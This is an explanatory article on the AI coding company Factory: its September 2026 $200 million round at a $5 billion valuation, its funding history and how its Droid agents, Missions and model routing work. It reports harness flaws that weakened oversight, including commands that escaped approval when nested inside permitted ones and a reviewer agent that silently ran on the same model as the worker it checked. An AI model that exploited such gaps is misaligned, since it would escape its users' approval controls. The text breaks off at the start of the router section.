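# Factory's $200 million funding round at a $5 billion valuation (September 2026)

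## What did Factory announce on September 15, 2026?

Factory is a San Francisco company that sells AI coding agents, mainly to large businesses. These programs carry out software tasks with little human help. Matan Grinberg, now its chief executive, and Eno Reyes founded the company in 2023. On September 15, 2026, Factory said it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $5 billion. In April it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, so its valuation more than tripled in five months.

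Factory put the news out in a press release on Business Wire, and the two founders wrote a post to go with it on the company's blog. Dina (2026), in *Factory raises $200M at a $5B valuation for its AI coding agents*, gives a detailed account of the deal based on the release. Dina puts Factory's total funding since its founding at more than $400 million. The sum is easy to check. Sacra's *Factory*, a company profile written before the September round, counts $220 million across four earlier rounds, which makes $420 million with the new money. (A summary box on the same profile has $215 million, but the total clears $400 million either way.)

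The company plans to spend the money on research, product, and global sales and marketing. *Factory raises $150M Series C* (Grinberg and Reyes, 2026) gave the same three purposes for the money raised in April, so the list gives little indication of what the new money will fund that April's did not. The April post, however, also named what Factory would build next: better routing of work between AI models, cost control, agents that run all the time, governance tools for large companies, and ways to measure how well the agents perform.

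In September Grinberg talked instead about customers moving from single coding agents to "software factories". The April post had already used that term, and in June Grinberg and Reyes (2026) developed the idea in *Factory 2.0*, describing a connected system of agents that improves over time by observing itself. The headline of the September release therefore gave the purpose of the round as scaling "self-improving" software development.

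### What a coding agent does

A language model on its own produces text. It can write a plausible fix for a bug, but a programmer still has to paste the fix into the right file, run the program and check whether it works. A coding agent does those steps too. It uses a model to choose an action, carries it out on a real code base, and uses the result to choose the next one.

Factory calls its agent Droid. According to Sacra, a developer states an outcome, such as fixing a bug or moving a service to a new system, and Droid explores the repository (where a project's code is stored), makes a plan, edits files, and runs commands and tests. If a test fails, Droid inspects the failure and revises its work. Finally, it submits a pull request, a proposed change that a human can approve or reject. The customer therefore pays for a change that has already gone through some testing, whereas an older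 coding assistant would have offered a suggestion.

Droid uses models from other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and from open-weight projects, whose trained models anyone with suitable hardware can run. Customers choose which models to use. Dina reports that they can also choose to run the system in a cloud that Factory manages, on their own servers, or in an "air-gapped" installation with no connection to outside networks. The last option matters to banks, defense agencies and others whose source code must stay on site.

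### Who invested

A venture round is a sale of new shares in a private company to investment funds at an agreed price. The company is usually young and wants to grow faster than it could on its own earnings. Since the shares do not trade on an exchange, that price tends to serve as the company's official value until the next round. The funds make money later if another company buys the business or it lists on the stock market.

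Dina names nine firms in the September round. CNA, the Singapore news outlet, names six of them and adds "among others", so Dina's list may be incomplete. Seven of the nine are also on the investor list Factory published in April.

| Firm in the September round | Kind of investor | On Factory's April list? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | Asset manager with a large private-equity business | Yes |
| Khosla Ventures | Venture capital | Yes, as lead investor |
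| Sequoia Capital | Venture capital | Yes |
| Insight Partners | Venture capital and private equity, mostly in software | Yes |
| Evantic Capital | Venture capital | Yes |
| Sound Ventures | Venture capital | No |
| NEA | Venture capital | Yes |
| Mantis VC | Venture capital | Yes |
| Clearlake | Private equity | No |

Three angel investors, individuals who put in their own money, joined them: Nico Rosberg, the former Formula One champion; Brad Gerstner, a technology investor; and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Dina again writes that the angels "include" these three, so there may be others.

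Seven investors from the April round bought again at roughly three times the price. Existing shareholders have usually seen more of the company's results than any outsider, so their return is real evidence of confidence. It is weaker evidence that an outsider would pay a price that values Factory at $5 billion, because a fund that already owns part of a company has a mixed interest in the next round. It would like to buy the new shares cheaply, but a high price raises the value it reports to its own backers for the shares it already holds.

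Judging that requires knowing how much of the $200 million came from new investors such as Sound Ventures and Clearlake, which neither Dina nor CNA reports. If new investors put in $10 million in total and earlier backers supplied the rest, the price would largely be the existing owners' own estimate, whereas $150 million from new investors would be much stronger evidence that outsiders accepted it.

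News that Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture firm, had also invested became public on October 5, almost three weeks after the announcement. Menlo is on neither the April nor the September list of investors. Companies often hold a round open after announcing it so that late investors can buy at the same price, and Menlo may have joined that way, either within the $200 million or on top of it. It may also have bought shares in a separate deal. The September reports don't show which happened, so it would be a mistake to count Menlo as a tenth firm in the round without a statement from Factory or Menlo.

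### What the $5 billion figure means

A valuation of this kind is the price of one new share multiplied by the number of shares in the company. The complication is whether to count the shares before the new ones exist or afterwards. The "pre-money" valuation covers the company without the new cash, and the "post-money" valuation includes it:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

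share sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

If the $5 billion valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the $200 million raised, Factory was worth $4.8 billion before the deal, and the round's investors bought 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%, of the company. If it is pre-money, Factory is worth $5.2 billion after the deal, and they bought 200 ÷ 5,200, or about 3.8%.

As a hypothetical example, if each new share costs $50, $200 million buys 4 million shares. If the $5 billion valuation is post-money, Factory has 96 million shares before the sale and 100 million after it, and those 100 million shares are worth $5 billion. If the valuation is pre-money, Factory has 100 million shares before the sale and 104 million after it. The investors get 4 million shares either way, but they own 4% of the company in the post-money case and about 3.8% in the pre-money case.

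Neither Dina nor CNA says whether the $5 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. Sacra labels the April figure post-money, which fits Grinberg and Reyes's own post about that round, where they wrote that the investment "puts Factory's valuation at $1.5B". If Factory used the same convention in September, 4% is the right answer, though this is an inference from the April round.

Whether the $5 billion is pre-money or post-money makes little difference to the size of the new investors' stake and slightly more to the claim that the valuation more than tripled. Dividing $5 billion by $1.5 billion gives 3.3, but a post-money $5 billion would include the $200 million just raised. For April's investors, a better measure of the gain compares the value just after their round with the value just before the new one. On Sacra's reading, April's $150 million bought 10% of Factory. That stake would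 now be worth $480 million if the $5 billion is post-money and $500 million if it is pre-money, or 3.2 to 3.3 times the original investment. Both figures assume that Factory issued no other shares in between, for instance to employees, which would lower them. The multiple would fall below three, to about 2.9, only if April's $1.5 billion were pre-money and September's $5 billion post-money.

The higher valuation also let Factory raise more money while selling a smaller share of the company. It sold about 4% for $200 million in September, compared with about 10% for $150 million in April. CNA reports that Cognition, a rival maker of coding agents, raised $2 billion at a $48 billion valuation earlier in September, which also works out to roughly 4%.

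The $5 billion valuation is based on the price a small group of investors agreed to pay for 4% of Factory, given what they expect the business to become. That price is limited evidence of what the other 96% is worth. Nobody offered $5 billion for the whole company, and the figure doesn't measure its cash, sales or profit.

Those shares may also carry better rights than Factory's other shares. Venture investors normally buy preferred stock, which has rights that the common stock of founders and employees lacks. Typically, these include a liquidation preference, which lets investors recover their original investment before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold. If September's investors owned 4% of Factory with such a preference and a buyer later paid $1 billion for the company, their 4% would come to $40 million. The preference would let them claim $200 million instead,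 provided no earlier investor's claim came first and used up the money. Because this protection makes a share worth more, multiplying its price by the total number of shares will tend to overstate their combined value.

### What Factory did not disclose

Dina and CNA do not report several details of the deal, including whether the September shares carry such a preference or any stronger right.

Both reports list the investors in the September round without identifying a lead investor. In most rounds, the lead negotiates the price and terms with the company, examines its accounts and contributes a large part of the money, and the others join on the agreed terms. Khosla Ventures led the April round, and Factory named several leaders for its 2025 round, including NEA, Sequoia, J.P. Morgan and the chipmaker Nvidia. Blackstone comes first in both lists for September, but that does not show who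 set the price. If one of the new investors set it, the $5 billion valuation would look more like an outside judgment than if one of the seven investors that already held shares did.

Neither report gives Factory's revenue. In April, Grinberg and Reyes said that revenue had doubled in each of the previous six months, but they didn't give the amounts. The closest measure of the business in September is the number of users, which Factory puts at hundreds of thousands of developers, according to Dina. In April it reported hundreds of thousands of daily users. These figures are too broad to show whether use of the product has grown at all, let alone as fast as the share price.

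There is no profit or loss figure either, so it is impossible to say how long the money will last. The $200 million would last 20 months at a loss of $10 million a month, but only five months at a loss of $40 million a month.

The reports also don't say whether all of the $200 million went to Factory. Founders, employees and early investors sometimes sell their own shares during a round, in which case the buyers pay them instead of the company. Factory says it will spend the money on research, product and sales, which suggests that most or all of it went to the company.

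## How did Factory get from its 2023 start to this round?

At the start of 2023 Matan Grinberg was a doctoral student in physics at Berkeley. As an undergraduate at Princeton he had studied string theory and published a paper with Juan Maldacena, a prominent string theorist. In a mid-2024 interview on Sequoia Capital's podcast, *Factory's Matan Grinberg and Eno Reyes Unleash the Droids on Software Development*, he recalled realizing about a year into the PhD that he was doing string theory because it was hard and not because he loved it. His research had already shifted from physics toward AI, and he was choosing between finance, a large technology company and a startup.

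Around then Grinberg saw a video of Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia who had also worked on string theory, and emailed him. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Factory*, the email arrived in March with a subject line that mentioned their shared field, and Maguire answered in less than an hour. A few days later they went for a walk that was planned for 30 minutes but lasted three hours, by Grinberg's account. Maguire told Grinberg to leave the PhD and then join Twitter, join a startup Maguire was involved with, or start a company.

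Grinberg had just run into Eno Reyes at a hackathon, an event where programmers build something in a day or two. Reyes had a computer science degree from Princeton and worked as a machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The two had many friends in common at Princeton but had never talked one-on-one. They met for coffee the day after the walk and began working on code generation. According to Maguire, once they had settled on the idea, they signed a term sheet (the outline of an investment), incorporated and started building within a day. Grinberg dates Factory's start to April 2023.

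The founders first incorporated as the San Francisco Droid Company. Grinberg disliked the word "agent", which at the time suggested an unreliable demo. They then changed the company's name on legal advice, because Lucasfilm, the studio behind *Star Wars*, is quick to defend its trademarks. They kept "Droid" for the product.

### Why the first product found few willing users

Factory began with a separate Droid for each kind of job. By June 2024 it had six, named Review, Test, Code, Knowledge, Project and Document. Several handled work that engineers tend to put off, such as writing documentation and checking each other's changes.

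In 2023, most programmers who used AI used autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggest the next few lines as the programmer types. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes a second. Delegating a whole job is a bigger commitment, because the developer has to describe the task, wait, and review changes that may run across many files. If the result is wrong, all of that time is lost. The employer also has to give an outside company's software access to its code, so its purchasing department gets involved.

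When Grinberg returned to Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2026, in the episode *Factory's Matan Grinberg*, he called the first two years a "journey in the desert". He said that neither engineers nor procurement teams were ready for full autonomy, and that being two years early amounted to being wrong. He conceded that the models were weaker then but thought habits mattered more, arguing that some older models still do well when people use them the way they now use agents. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, said she thought better models were the most important change.

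Factory's own results from 2024 lend Huang some support. That June the company announced a record score of 19% on SWE-bench, a test built from real problems that programmers had already solved in open-source projects. The previous best was 14%. Developers had good reason to turn down an agent that failed about four times in five. But reviewing code and writing documentation may be easier than the problems in that test, so Factory's customers could have seen a better success rate on the work they gave it.

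### Giving the revenue back

Six months after Factory started, its customers included two public companies and two private ones worth more than $10 billion each, according to Sequoia. Factory wrote in *Announcing our $5M fundraise from Sequoia and Lux* (2023) that engineers at top organizations were using Droids to save thousands of hours. The following June, the company said it had doubled its customer base "month over month" and named Bubble, Nav, Podium and Stord among its customers.

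Grinberg gave a far less flattering account of the early years in the 2026 interview. He said the team learned to sell to large companies before it had a good product, and revenue reached just under $2 million while the developers who were meant to use the Droids did not like them. Managers sign software contracts, but if their developers ignore the tool, the customer is likely to leave when the contract runs out. Grinberg expected customers to leave, so Factory returned their money before they asked for it and told them the product should be ready in about three months.

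Some customers were content with this and others were confused. A few did not know whether they could take the money back, so the refund may have been less complete than the story suggests. Grinberg says all of those customers got their money back, while Sequoia says in its summary of the episode that "nearly all" of the revenue was returned. He also says none of the roughly 20 employees left, although AI labs were offering them far more money.

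Grinberg is the only source for the refund, and he named no customer who received one. He told the story to Sequoia, which has invested in every Factory round and benefits from an account that makes Factory's founder look principled. But he said he discussed it with Maguire at the time, so Sequoia could tell if he had invented it. The story is also unflattering to him, since he admits in it that the product behind at least some of those early announcements was poor.

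Grinberg gave no date for it either. Late 2024 or early 2025 seems most likely, because Factory opened its product to individual sign-ups in the first half of 2025, which would fit the promise of three more months. NEA's *Factory: The Platform for Agent-Native Development* (2025), a post by the venture firm that led that year's round, also reports growth of 200% a quarter throughout 2025, citing Factory's figure. That means revenue tripled every three months, which is much easier for a company that has just handed back most of its revenue. At that rate, $100,000 a quarter would become $2.7 million after three quarters.

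If this dating is right, Factory had raised about $20 million by then, and the refund cost it up to a tenth of that.

### Moving into the terminal

Factory released Droid as a command-line tool on September 25, 2025, though Grinberg remembers the date as September 26. A command line, or terminal, is a text window where a developer types instructions to the computer, and many programmers spend much of their day in one. A developer can give the agent a small job there, see what it does, and try a larger job next time, without first having to reorganize a department around the tool.

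An earlier version of the product was already public. TBPN Digest's *Factory AI launches Droids* (2025), a summary of an interview with Grinberg that May, describes Droids that connected to the systems where large companies log their tasks and errors. Factory was then selling specific results, such as finishing a four-month migration of old software in two weeks, so it competed with systems integrators, the consulting firms that install and update software for big organizations.

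Factory explained at the time why it started in the terminal, so that decision is better documented than the refund. In the September 2025 release, Grinberg said the aim was to let teams change their behavior "without rewriting their entire workflow". He gave much the same account in 2026, saying that the earlier product had required too big a change and that the new one worked where developers already did. The new product also worked with models from any supplier, and Factory promoted it by citing its first place on a benchmark of terminal tasks.

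Grinberg also credits models that had improved enough to need fewer guardrails and developers who had become more willing to delegate. By late 2025, he said, most engineers used autocomplete and many had started asking an agent in a chat window to make whole changes. Some changed their minds after Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, began posting favorably about working this way.

Factory's rivals probably did much to change those habits. Anthropic's terminal agent, Claude Code, was already popular enough that Factory's release used it as a point of comparison, so it is hard to say how much of Factory's later growth came from Droid's design and how much from a market that other companies had opened. The timing fits both explanations, because the six months of doubling revenue that Factory reported in April 2026 began around the time of the release.

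Factory's named customers also became larger. The 2025 release listed MongoDB, Bayer and the accounting firm Ernst & Young, and by April 2026 the company had also named Adobe, Palo Alto Networks and the payments company Adyen. Both lists include Nvidia, which is also a Factory investor. Sacra reports that in August 2026 Factory launched a $100 million partner network with systems integrators such as Wipro, the kind of firm it had been competing with 15 months earlier. That month it also extended Droids to departments such as finance, sales and marketing.

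### The funding rounds

The table combines the amounts Factory announced with share prices from Forge's *Factory AI IPO*. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, takes its figures from certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that set out the classes of shares a company may issue.

| Round | Amount announced | Valuation | Lead investor | Multiple of previous valuation | Share price | Multiple of previous share price |
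|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, November 2023 | $5M | $36.7M (Forge's estimate) | Sequoia and Lux Capital | – | $0.20 | – |
| Series A, June 2024 | $15M | $120M | Sequoia | 3.3 | $0.69 | 3.5 |
| Series B, September 2025 | $50M | $300M | NEA | 2.5 | $1.36 | 2.0 |
| Series C, April 2026 | $150M | $1.5B | Khosla Ventures | 5.0 | $5.77 | 4.2 |
| September 2026 | $200M | $5B | Not disclosed | 3.3 | $14.65 | 2.5 |

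Factory did not give a valuation when it announced the seed round. Grinberg has said the company was worth $5 million when it started. That looks inconsistent with Forge's $36.7 million, but he was probably referring to an earlier investment. Forge lists 25 million seed shares at $0.04 each, a fifth of the price in the table. Those shares cost $1 million in total, which would have bought 20% of the company at a $5 million valuation, a plausible stake for a first investor.

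The $120 million Series A valuation comes from Factory's own announcement. Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia Backs AI Startup That Automates Engineering Tasks* (2024) says only that investors valued Factory at more than $100 million.

Factory's valuation made its largest jump between September 2025 and April 2026, rising fivefold in under seven months. Series B investors had agreed to their price before the terminal tool had any public record, so the April round was the first in which investors could consider its results.

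The announced amounts add up to $420 million, but Forge's total is $326.7 million. The figures nearly match for the seed round, the Series A and the April 2026 round, so almost all of the gap comes from the other two rounds. Forge lists $35.5 million for September 2025, when the announced amount was $50 million, and $120 million for September 2026, when it was $200 million.

September's gap may have arisen because investors bought some of their shares from existing holders. If that explains the whole gap, Factory received $120 million and the sellers received $80 million. Factory may also have issued more shares under a filing that Forge has not picked up. Forge does not audit its data, and its listing contains no evidence for one explanation over the other.

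### What April's investors have gained

If the $5 billion is post-money and Factory issued no other shares between the two rounds, the announced valuations imply that April's investors hold shares worth about 3.2 times what they paid. Forge's prices imply a smaller gain, with $10 million invested in April at $5.77 a share now worth $25.4 million at $14.65, or roughly 2.5 times the investment.

New shares explain part of the difference. A company's valuation is its share price times its number of shares, so issuing stock, to employees for example, can make the valuation rise faster than the share price. But Forge values Factory at $4.15 billion after the September deal, below the announced $5 billion. Its estimate implies about 283 million shares, whereas a $5 billion valuation at $14.65 a share would need 341 million. Factory may be counting shares that Forge leaves out, such as stock set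 aside for future employees.

Alternatively, some of September's investors may have paid more than $14.65. If Forge's share count is right and the missing $80 million bought new shares at a higher price, a $5 billion valuation would require a price of about $17.40, three times what April's investors paid. Factory has sold shares at two prices in one round before, since Forge lists one class of Series B shares at $1.36 and another at $1.23.

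Forge's listing also shows, as the news reports did not, that the September shares carry a liquidation preference of one times the purchase price and rank equally with the preferred shares from every earlier round, which have the same preference. If a sale of Factory brought in too little to repay all of these investors, the September investors would have to share the proceeds with the earlier ones.

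## How do Factory's agents carry out a software task?

A "flaky" test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the code. *Why model routing must be in the harness* (Singhal, 2026) uses one to show how Droid works through a task.

A developer asks Droid to fix the test. The request goes to the harness, the software that Factory has built around the model. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions and a description of each tool the model may use, then sends this message to the model. The model returns an action to take, such as opening the log of the last failed run. It can't open a file itself, so the harness opens the log, adds the contents to the message and sends everything back. Each exchange is called a turn. Models keep no memory between calls, so every turn has to repeat most of what came before.

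Droid spends the early turns exploring. In Singhal's example, it reads the log, finds some code that retries the failing call, reproduces the failure and maps the part of the code base involved. It then runs the tests under load and sees two sets of tests conflicting over the same test data. The failure is therefore a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two processes acts first. Factory may use a stronger and more expensive model for that diagnosis. The model writes a plan of edits, and the harness makes them, runs the tests and returns any error messages to the model for another try. When the tests pass, Droid opens a pull request.

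Running the code lets the agent catch many of its own mistakes, but a single pass is weak evidence that a flaky test is fixed. A test that fails one time in 20 will pass 95% of the time without a fix. Droid would need 59 passes in a row before the chance of getting them without a fix fell below 5%. It is much better to find conditions that trigger the failure, as the run under load does here, and then check that the test passes under those conditions.

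### What the harness adds

Other coding agents use the same loop. Bui (2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that assigns different models to different kinds of work, separates planning from execution, and loads tool descriptions only when it needs them. Droid has versions of all three features, so any advantage must come from how well Factory builds them.

Much of that work goes into the tools. Singhal, Tchourakov and colleagues reported in *Droid* (2025) that failed tool calls were the main obstacle to finishing a task, and that complicated input formats made failures far more common. Factory therefore kept the tools few and their inputs simple. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a task takes 50 tool calls and each works 98% of the time, all 50 will work in about 36% of tasks, compared with about 60% if each works 99% of the time. Droid can often recover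 from a failed call, so the real effect is smaller, but each recovery takes time and costs money.

The harness also adapts the tools to the model. Some models edit files best by giving a passage and its replacement, others by writing a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add. Droid gives each model the editing tool that suits it, so supporting many companies' models involves more than letting users choose one.

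At the start of a session, the harness gives the model details of the computer it is working on, including the installed programming languages and the programs already running. It also shows how long slow commands took, so that the model can avoid repeating them, and it stops commands after a short time limit unless the model has specified a longer one.

Singhal and colleagues found that models in a long session give more weight to recent text than to the instructions at the start. This is one reason Droid keeps a to-do list. Each time it crosses off an item, the updated list is added to the end of the history, where the model is most likely to act on it. The harness inserts reminders at suitable points for the same reason. Developers can also check Droid's progress on the list.

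The harness rates commands by risk, and the user sets an autonomy level that determines which ones run without a person's approval. Factory was still adjusting these rules in late 2026, according to Releasebot's *Factory AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's own notes. On November 13 the company extended sandboxing, which limits what a command can reach, to Windows 11. Since November 14, Droid has rated an ordinary upload of changes to a shared repository as medium risk, but a forced upload, which can overwrite other people's work, is still high risk. On December 3 Factory fixed a flaw that had let some commands run without approval when nested inside a permitted one.

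### Compaction and what it loses

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long session can exceed that limit. Droid handles this by replacing the older part of the history with a summary, which is called compaction.

*Compressing Context* (Luan, 2025) describes two thresholds, one that triggers compaction and a lower one that sets how much history remains afterwards. With thresholds of 200,000 and 50,000 tokens, for example, the harness keeps roughly the latest 50,000 tokens when the history reaches 200,000 and summarizes the rest. The next time the history fills up, the harness summarizes only the messages it is dropping and merges them into the existing summary. Setting the thresholds closer together preserves more recent detail but makes compaction more frequent. Each round needs an extra model call and makes the provider's cached copy of the history less useful.

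The summary has fixed headings for the user's goal, file changes, decisions and next steps, which makes it harder for the model writing it to leave one out. To find out what still gets lost, Factory compacted real sessions containing 36,611 messages, then asked questions that an agent could answer only if particular details had survived. In Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 5. Factory's method averaged 3.70, Anthropic's 3.44 and OpenAI's 3.35. But Factory's method scored only 2.45 for knowing which files the agent had read or changed, and the other two scored slightly lower.

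In one of these sessions, an agent spent 178 messages tracking down a login failure. The agent could give the error code, the web address where the error occurred and the cause, an expired database connection, when it worked from Factory's summary, but little more than the fact that logins had been failing when it worked from OpenAI's. Factory picked that example, wrote the questions and designed the grading, and the questions cover the same topics as the headings in its summaries. Factory's narrow lead therefore deserves less weight than the poor file-tracking score, which the company had no reason to exaggerate.

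An agent fixing the flaky test could recover some of what was lost by using Git, the system that records changes to code, to list the files it has edited. But Git doesn't record which explanations the agent has ruled out, so the agent may investigate one of them again.

Compaction can remove a customer's instructions too. Companies can attach scripts called hooks that add text to a session, such as a rule about which libraries to use. Releasebot's notes for November 13 list a fix that preserves text from two kinds of hook during compaction, so before then Droid could lose that text partway through a long task.

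### Missions

Some projects are too large for one session, even with compaction. *How Missions Work* (Luan, 2026) gives two reasons for dividing them among several agents. First, a long history full of irrelevant material distracts a model from its current job. Second, an agent that has just written code judges it poorly, because its earlier reasoning inclines it to confirm what it did.

A Mission, Factory's mode for such projects, runs as follows:

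1. The user describes the project. A planning agent, the orchestrator, asks questions until the requirements are clear.
2. The orchestrator writes a checklist of things the finished software must do. One of Luan's examples is a catalog that shows guests "Sign in for pricing" and shows real prices after they log in. The checklist comes before the plan, so that the plan can't shape the definition of success.
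3. The orchestrator divides the project into features, assigns checklist items to each, and groups the features into milestones. The user approves the plan.
4. A program starts a new agent, called a worker, for each feature in order. The worker receives a short specification with conditions for completion. It writes tests first and then the code.
5. At the end of a milestone, new agents called validators check the work. Some read the code and the record of how the worker produced it. Others operate the software as a user would and compare its behavior with the checklist.
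6. Validators report problems but do not fix them. The orchestrator turns their reports into new features for workers, and the milestone goes through validation again. If the work gets stuck, the orchestrator stops and hands control back to the user.

By default, the validator uses a model from a different family than the worker's. Factory's *Introducing Missions* lists Anthropic's Claude models for planning and coding and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex for validation. The post is dated February 2025 but must be from 2026, given the models it names. Models from one family tend to have similar training, so they may misread a requirement in the same way. Singhal argues that a useful validator should have different weaknesses from the model it checks.

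Suppose workers get 10 features in 100 wrong and a validator normally misses one error in five. If its misses are unrelated to the workers' mistakes, two bad features get through. If it shares the misunderstanding behind five of the errors, it will miss all five and probably one of the others, so six get through. Singhal gives no measurement of how much using a validator from a different model family helps in practice. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, so they will still make some of the same mistakes.

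The separation also depends on the harness running the chosen model. Until a fix on November 23, a helper agent assigned a model that the user couldn't run would silently use the session's main model instead, according to Releasebot. A reviewer set up to use a second model family could therefore have run on the same model as the agent it was reviewing.

Luan reports figures for one Mission, which built a clone of the workplace chat app Slack in 16.5 hours. The orchestrator planned 40 features in six milestones. No milestone passed validation on the first attempt, and four of the six needed four rounds. Workers had handed over the code as finished, but the validators found 81 problems, 65 of them serious enough to block progress, and the orchestrator added 21 features to fix them. Validation took 37% of the running time. The result was 38,800 lines of code, just over half of them tests.

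All that rework makes a Mission's cost hard to predict. In *Planning & Validation*, Factory suggests a rough estimate of one agent run per feature plus two per milestone. That gives 52 runs for the Slack clone, but it took 90 (63 worker runs and 27 validator runs), plus another 94 runs by helper agents. Factory warns that its formula gives a minimum.

The typical Mission is smaller. Singhal puts the median at 423 turns over ten sessions and about twelve hours. When Missions launched, the median Mission took about two hours, compared with eight minutes for an ordinary Droid session. The increase to twelve hours may mean that customers now give Droid larger projects, but running time is a poor measure of how much work agents do, because they spend much of it waiting for software to build and tests to finish.

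People still have to supervise Missions. Factory warns in its documentation that they are "not fire-and-forget" and explains what to do when one freezes. If a worker is stuck on a feature, for example, the user can tell the orchestrator to mark the feature as complete and return to it later, so a feature marked complete may be unfinished.

Factory also recommends that a code base reach at least level 4 on its five-level scale of readiness for agents. In particular, the project needs scripts that can start the software and operate it like a user, because validators can't reliably test it without them. Factory promotes Missions for modernizing old systems, but these often lack such scripts, so customers with old systems may have a lot of preparation to do first.

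### From coding agents to a software factory

A person starts a Mission. In the software factory that Factory described in June 2026 as part of Factory 2.0, work can also begin with a signal, such as a bug report, a customer complaint or an alert from running software. Agents sort the signals, plan changes, then build, test, review, release and monitor them. Monitoring produces more signals, which restart the process. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani describes this kind of system as many agent loops feeding one review gate, with a human in charge of the outer loop.

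Factory 2.0 was largely a way to connect products that already existed or were about to launch. The new feature Grinberg and Reyes announced that day was a view in the desktop app for managing the whole system. Several of the parts also resemble the separate Droids for review, testing and documentation that Factory sold in 2024.

Droid can review the pull request that fixes the flaky test and, since June, can also check it for security flaws. According to Alrifai (2026), in *Introducing Automated Security Review*, it comments on the affected lines, giving the severity of each problem and suggesting a fix. This check covers only the proposed change, so Factory's *Security Review* also offers an audit of the whole code base, which can find flaws in older code.

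Another Droid then tests only the parts of the application that the change affects, filling in forms and calling the program's services. It attaches visual evidence to the pull request, as Alrifai explained in *Automated QA* (2026). Once the change is merged, AutoWiki, which Factory uses to generate documentation, updates the relevant pages.

Incident Response, which Factory introduced in July, handles problems in software already in use. A customer connects Droid to the Slack channel where its monitoring tools post alerts. When an alert arrives, Droid opens a session on a machine that stays available between tasks, investigates, and reports back in Slack. It may also prepare a fix. According to Factory's *Incident Response* (2026), Droid then adds what it learned to a runbook, a set of notes for later incidents. Factory launched the product as a private preview and told customers to request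 access.

The amount of human review depends on the customer. Amplifying's *Factory Droid*, an outside analysis of public GitHub data, found that 34% of the merged pull requests from Factory's hosted workflow had a recorded review before merging, and some of those reviews may have come from bots. Nine people opened the 149 pull requests in its latest sample, so the figure is a poor guide to what large companies do in private repositories. Someone may also read a change and merge it without leaving a review. Still, using Factory's workflow doesn't guarantee that a second person has checked the code.

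In August, Factory extended Droid to other departments, where it relies on connections to the applications they use. Factory's *Connect Droid to the tools that run your company* (2026) gives the example of a financial forecast that changes after the month's accounts close. Droid collects revenue from Stripe, expected sales from Salesforce and expenses from Expensify, ranks the likely causes of the change and links each to its source.

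The agent loop works much as it does for code, but no test suite can verify an explanation of a forecast. In Factory's example, the finance team has to check the causes and correct the assumptions. Since December 3, Droid has also edited existing spreadsheets and documents instead of creating new copies, so a mistake now goes into the original.

Access to more company data also creates a risk that Droid could show employees information they aren't allowed to see. Releasebot's notes for December 2 include a fix that stops Droid from reading Slack threads in channels that the person asking can't access. Administrators can choose which applications employees may connect, but that alone would not have prevented this problem at a company that allowed Slack.

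### Where Droid can run

Factory's hosting options differ in how far a customer's data travels. Factory's *Deployment Patterns* sets out three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where Droid runs | Where requests to the model go | Role of Factory's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-managed | Developers' computers and the company's build servers | Model providers or the customer's own gateway | Coordination, sign-in and optional analytics |
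| Hybrid | The customer's own infrastructure | The customer's gateway or its accounts with cloud providers | Optional, with limited organization and project data |
| Air-gapped | A network with no outside connection | Models inside that network | None while Droid is running |

Droid can run on the developer's own computer even in the cloud-managed arrangement. Customers who want it to keep working after they close their laptops can rent a machine in Factory's cloud. Factory runs a separate European service that stores session contents and processes model requests in Europe, although account and billing data stay in the United States.

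According to Releasebot, only Enterprise customers have been able to stop Droid from syncing session contents since November 20. Those contents include prompts and the results of tool calls, which can contain source code.

Factory recommends giving Droid a high level of autonomy only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, and never on a computer with permanent access to production systems. According to Factory's *Airgapped Deployment*, the version of Droid for air-gapped networks doesn't contact Factory but can still run arbitrary commands, so the customer's network has to provide the isolation.

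The air-gapped version supports the full agent loop and Missions. It lacks the Slack integration, built-in web search, automatic updates, Factory's model router and the reports that rate how ready a code base is for agents. The customer must also supply at least one model, usually an open-weight one. In August Factory announced support for running Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. A customer that installs only this model can still run a Mission, but the same model will both write and validate the code.

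## How does Factory choose between AI models, and how much does that save?

Customers whose networks are open to outside services can use dozens of models through Droid, at very different prices. Factory's *Available Models*, which serves as its price list, gives each model a multiplier that sets how much it costs to use. In September 2026 the multiplier was 4 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2 for Claude Opus 5, 0.38 for the open-weight Kimi K2.7 Code and 0.12 for MiniMax M3, also open-weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna normally has a multiplier of 0.08, a fiftieth of Fable's.

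That fits Singhal's claim that prices differ more than fiftyfold among models capable of serious agent work. The everyday choice involves a smaller gap. Gergely estimates in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that a leading model costs 10 to 20 times as much as a cheap, average one. Opus 5 costs about 17 times as much as MiniMax M3.

Agents make this gap expensive because one task can take hundreds of model calls. If each call costs 5 cents on Opus 5, a task with 200 calls costs $10. The same calls on MiniMax M3 would cost 60 cents. *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (Goldman, 2026) describes developers returning from lunch to find an agent had spent thousands of dollars. Grinberg told Sequoia Capital that some banks were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on trivial questions, such as what the weather was.

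Employees often don't know which cheaper models can do a job, so many choose the most expensive one to be safe. Factory Router chooses a model for them. Factory launched it as a research preview on June 1, 2026, and has since made it generally available.

### How the router decides

*Factory Router*, an anonymous analysis of text embedded in the Droid program in early June, gives the most detailed description of the first version. Its author had to infer parts of the design, so some details may be wrong.

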